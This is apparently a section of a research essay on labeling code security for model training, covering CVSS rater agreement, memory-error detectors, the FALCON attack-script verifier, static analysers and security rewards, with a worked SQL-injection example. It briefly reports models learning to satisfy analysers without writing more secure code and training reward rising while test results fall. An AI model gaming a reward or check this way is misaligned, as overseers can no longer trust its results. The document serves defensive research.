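As Airey (2026) notes in *High Accuracy, Low Understanding*, raters assign CVSS metrics from short descriptions that are often ambiguous. The shop's function had four correct scores, from 6.5 to 9.8, because raters had to guess who could use the search box and what the database account could do. A short context sheet removes the guessing:

| Context | The shop |
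|---|---|
| Who the attacker is | Any visitor, including guests without an account |
| What the attacker controls | The product name, and their own name if they sign up |
| What the database account may do | Read orders, but not change or delete them |
| What the shop must protect | Other customers' orders |

Only one of the four scores, 7.5, fits this sheet.

Aviv and colleagues also specified one system design for each threat when they asked people to rate threats in their study of Google's payment protocol for AI shopping agents. They did this because a threat's score can depend on the design. For example, the threat of an attacker reusing a customer's signed authorisation scores 6.3 if a single agent handles the purchase and 6.7 if several agents can use the authorisation at once.

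A label made this way is correct only for the deployment described on the sheet, so the model's input has to include the sheet too. Some raters will still overlook part of it, as some did with the administrator's credentials in the CVSS survey.

### Narrower questions and worked examples

The eight raters in the payments study never chose a severity. For each threat they answered 21 narrower questions: the 11 base metrics of CVSS 4.0, and ten on features of AI agents that could make the threat worse, such as memory or the use of tools. Each of these ten answers counts as 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers then calculated the severity themselves:

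- Severity = 0.97 × (CVSS base score + sum of the ten answers) / 2

The 0.97 is a small discount because nobody had yet observed these attacks in real use.

Each rater first completed two calibration examples, which the researchers excluded from the results. Everyone then rated the same five threats and one of two batches of ten, for a total of 120 ratings of 25 threats. The raters worked independently, and their ratings gave the 92.3% exact agreement, alpha of 0.802 and AC2 of 0.984 reported earlier.

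These three figures describe the same disagreements, which affected 7.7% of pairs. If each disagreement was by one band, the average squared difference between two ratings of the same threat is 0.077. Alpha compares this with the average squared difference between any two ratings in the whole set, which must be about 0.39 for alpha to be 0.802, since 1 − 0.077 / 0.39 = 0.80. That average is small because most ratings fell in neighbouring bands, and this lowers alpha for the same level of disagreement.

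AC2 compares each disagreement with the largest one the scale allows. On a five-band scale from none to critical, the largest squared difference is 16, so a one-band disagreement counts only a sixteenth as much as one between none and critical. With a mean squared difference of 0.077, agreement before the correction for chance is 1 − 0.077 / 16, or 99.5%, and AC2 can be only slightly lower.

The eight raters matched the original rater's bands in 111 of 120 ratings. This measure is separate from their agreement with each other, because they could have agreed perfectly and still rarely matched the original rater.

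No group rated the threats without the rubric or the examples, so the study can't show how much either helped. The formula also hides some disagreement. Because it averages two scores, raters whose CVSS scores differ by a full point end up less than half a point apart, and the medium band is three points wide. Agreement on the 21 answers could be much lower than agreement on the bands, and a builder who wants a model to learn those answers would have to measure agreement on them separately.

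Calibration examples are still worth trying because they take raters little time. Wunder and colleagues found that 30% of CVSS users had never read the documentation. They also found that an assessment takes about five minutes, so two examples would add roughly ten minutes per rater. The best examples would cover rules people are known to misread, such as whether opening a web page counts as user interaction.

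Software can also point raters to the relevant facts. *Tool-Assisted CVSS Vulnerability Scoring* (2026) tested a tool that highlights keywords while people score flaws, using 389 participants from the crowdwork sites Amazon MTurk and Prolific. The tool didn't consistently improve accuracy across levels of expertise, but it helped with some types of flaw, including writes past the end of a buffer, and with the metrics for attack complexity, privileges required and scope. It could also make people more confident, which is a drawback when their accuracy doesn't improve. Participants improved significantly on later tasks, so the tool may be more useful for training raters than for assisting them.

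*A Sentence-Level Approach to Understanding Software Vulnerability Fixes* (2025) measured time savings with a different tool, which picks out the sentences about a vulnerability in long reports and links them to the code. People with the tool spent 3.44 minutes on each CVE and had an average score of 3.88, while people without it spent 7.09 minutes and had an average score of 3.46. They were analysing vulnerabilities rather than assigning CVSS scores, so raters may save less time.

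### What running the code can settle

AddressSanitizer is a memory-error detector that developers build into a test version of a C or C++ program. It stops the program when the code reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Carlini and colleagues write that such tools perfectly separate real bugs from a model's false reports. They sent 112 bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6 to Firefox, and all of them turned out to be real.

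The detector can prove that a flaw exists, but how serious the flaw is and how hard it would be to exploit are still matters of expert opinion. Carlini and colleagues found one such flaw in FFmpeg, a video library. FFmpeg numbers the slices of each video frame and uses 65,535 to mean "no slice here". If an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, a real slice gets that number, and FFmpeg then writes outside its memory. The detector proves that this write happens. But the attacker can write only a few bytes, and Carlini and colleagues judged that the flaw wasn't critical and would be hard to exploit.

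The same flaw shows that the absence of a crash proves little. It had been in FFmpeg's code since 2010, even though FFmpeg is one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-error detector | This input makes the program misuse memory | Severity, and flaws that don't involve memory |
| Reproduction of an attack | The attack works in this setup | Whether real installations match the setup |
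| Security test | The program does or doesn't stop this attack | Every attack the test doesn't try |

The half-repaired version of the shop's function handles the product name safely but still inserts the customer's name into the command. It passes a test with an attack in the search box, and fails only if somebody also writes a test with a malicious name at sign-up.

Design flaws are even harder to catch with executable checks. Suppose the shop lets anyone reset a password by entering the customer's date of birth. The code does what its designers intended, so no detector will stop it, and a test based on the same design will pass. A person has to judge whether a date of birth is adequate proof of identity.

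Checks can also be wrong. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a system in which a language model writes attack scripts and a separate verifier judges the results of running them. A script can appear to succeed by performing the forbidden operation itself, or by replacing the function it was supposed to attack. In one set of tests, FALCON rejected 11% of its scripts after checking for such problems.

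FALCON reports "insecure" if a valid attack works, "secure" if valid attacks ran and all failed, and "no evidence" if no valid attack ran. Dataset builders would benefit from using a "no evidence" category too, because without one a broken test looks like safe code. A "secure" result means only that the program survived the attacks FALCON tried. When coding agents using GPT-5.4 repaired their work with FALCON's feedback, the share of 186 repository tasks that met the benchmark's security standard rose from 20% to 25%. In the other tasks, either the attacks missed a problem or the agents couldn't fix one that the attacks found.

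Running the code also makes the remaining judgement easier. GPT-5.2 was right 61% of the time when it judged from the source code whether a program was secure, and 88% of the time when it read a record of a single run. FALCON's fixed rules, which use no language model, classified about 97.5% of such records correctly. These figures come from attack inputs with known results, so they measure how well each method interprets an attack, not how well it finds one.

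### An analyser's mistakes and an expert's

A static analyser always produces the same result for the same code, and no panel of experts can be that consistent. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) measured the errors of both in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*.

Two software engineers, one with seven years of experience and the other with eight, labeled 50 AI-written programs as secure or not secure. They agreed on 33, a kappa of 0.36. One engineer called 30 programs secure and the other 17, and in 15 of their 17 disagreements it was the first who called the program secure. They mostly differed in how strict they were, so a clearer cut-off might have removed much of that difference.

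The analysers were Bandit and Semgrep, which both match code against lists of risky patterns. On the SecEvalPlus benchmark, one model wrote 102 working programs, 89 of which failed a security test. The analysers flagged five of those 89. On RiskyPy, a benchmark built from tasks whose solutions tend to trigger the analysers, they flagged at least 80% of each model's insecure programs but also most of the secure ones. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, 48% of the flagged programs were insecure, compared with 46% of all its working programs, so a flag was almost no evidence that a program was insecure.

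Suppose each expert misses a certain kind of flaw 30% of the time, at random, while an analyser always misses it. A majority of five experts catches the flaw 84% of the time, but running the analyser five times never catches it. However, one known example is enough to reveal the analyser's gap, and a developer who adds the missing rule closes it for every future label. Measuring an expert's 30% miss rate takes many examples, and the expert may still miss some of these flaws after training.

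An analyser is therefore a good labeler for patterns it has been tested on. Even then, a correct match can be the wrong label in context. BaxBench, a benchmark of web applications, requires each server to accept connections from outside its own machine, but Semgrep warns against the setting that allows this. When Lunghi and colleagues passed such warnings to models, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt told them to put the task first. This usually made the application unreachable.

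### Rewards from analysers and tests

A model can't learn from a reward that is the same for every answer. In the pilot evaluation of *SecureCodeRL*, four versions of a small model each answered 20 prompts. Bandit found nothing to penalise, so the security score added the same 0.40 to every answer's total reward. The average total was 0.40 for three versions and 0.41 for the fourth.

The clean result is weak evidence that the models write secure code. The prompts were programming puzzles, which offer few chances to write a vulnerability. Between 40% and 85% of each version's programs weren't valid Python, and Bandit can't find insecure patterns in code it can't parse.

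Broken code causes the same problem on a larger scale. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, tested three older methods for making models write safer code. They compared the verdicts of CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, with tests that check both function and security:

| Method | Secure according to CodeQL | Working and secure according to tests | Doesn't work |
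|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 60.0% |

PromSec keeps revising its prompt until an analyser finds no weaknesses. It has the best CodeQL result but also the most broken programs. Many of these programs failed for reasons other than missed flaws, so the gap between the first two columns exaggerates how many flaws CodeQL missed. The gap does show that a security reward needs a test of whether the code works.

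Models can also learn to satisfy an analyser without writing more secure code. On RiskyPy, Lunghi and colleagues made 12 comparisons between models with and without an analyser's guidance. The guidance significantly increased the share of working programs with no warnings in all 12, but a separate security judge confirmed a significant gain in only two. One of their methods, which inserts warnings while the model writes, raised DeepSeek's share of working and secure programs from 52.5% to 64.4%. Asking the model to criticise its own code without an analyser raised it to 63.5%.

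Wu and colleagues trained their vulnerability reward model partly to avoid using analysers, which cover a fixed list of weaknesses and languages and are slow for training that needs thousands of verdicts. Analysers also often need code that compiles, while many training tasks ask for a single function, which may not compile on its own.

*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* relies less on an analyser. A language model repairs vulnerable code to make training examples, and CodeQL and manual spot checks screen the repairs. During reinforcement learning, another model rewards each piece of code that implements a defence and spreads a penalty over the whole program if it detects a vulnerability. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the share of correct and secure answers rose from 28.9% to 38.5% in C and C++, and from 45.0% to 54.2% in Python. Some faulty repairs may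 have passed the screening, because CodeQL can miss many vulnerabilities. When FALCON's developers tested CodeQL on 119 security tasks, it caught 34% of the insecure cases and wrongly flagged 18% of the secure ones.

The most direct comparison of rewards comes from the same FALCON study. Half of each reward came from functional tests and half from a security signal. The table gives the share of answers that were both correct and secure on tests the models hadn't trained on:

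| Security signal | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser (REAL) | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Learned reward model (SecCodePRM) | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Analyser and learned model | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and analyser | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and learned model | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Every model improved on its own training reward, but training the smaller model against the analyser or the learned reward eventually lowered its test results while the reward kept rising. Adding FALCON to either of those signals helped, but averaging the two didn't, probably because both evaluate code without running it and so miss some of the same flaws.

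FALCON's reward can also miss flaws. In training, a program loses the security reward only if a fixed rule detects a successful attack, so "no evidence" earns the same reward as "secure". This protects correct code from false alarms, but the model isn't penalized for flaws the attacks never reach. Le, Jang and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the same attack scripts could teach a model to resist only those scripts. The final results also come from tests, so they could miss some of the same flaws.

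### A procedure for labeling the shop's function

A builder can now label the shop's function with very little voting. The procedure starts from the context sheet and sends each question to the cheapest source that can answer it reliably:

| Question | Who or what answers it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does a search for `lamp` return the visitor's own lamp orders? | Functional test | Yes |
| Does typing `x' OR 'a'='a` return other customers' orders? | Security test | Yes |
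| Can the same attack delete an order? | Security test with the shop's real database permissions | No |
| Can a customer sign up with a name that changes the command? | One expert reads the sign-up code, then writes a test | Yes |
| Does the sheet match how the shop actually runs? | One expert checks the settings | Yes |
| Is the loss of confidentiality high or low? | Panel | High, by four votes to one |
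| What is the severity? | CVSS formula | 7.5 |

The second test shows that the function is vulnerable in this shop, so experts don't need to vote on it. If the attack had failed, the builder would record which attacks had run and ask one expert to look for a route that hadn't been tried. Where possible, the expert should answer with a new test. When only one expert answers a set of questions, a second expert should label a random sample of them, because otherwise the first expert's mistakes would go unnoticed.

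Before paying for a panel, the builder can calculate whether its answer could change the label. In this shop, a high loss of confidentiality gives a score of 7.5 and a low one gives 5.3, so the answer determines whether the severity is high or medium. If visitors needed an account, the scores would be 6.5 and 4.3, both medium, so one expert would be enough for a model that only has to learn the severity band.

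The panel members first work through one example of a high loss and one of a low loss, then answer separately and give their reasons. The builder keeps all five votes, the sheet, the test results and the date, and combines the votes with a method that suits the cause of the disagreement.

For a preference pair, the builder can skip the severity questions. The original function fails both security tests and the parameterised query passes both, so the builder can label the pair without asking an expert to compare them. If the second answer is the half-repaired function, it passes the search-box test but fails the sign-up test, so the builder can label it safer than the original but still vulnerable. Without the sign-up test, it would get the same label as the complete repair.
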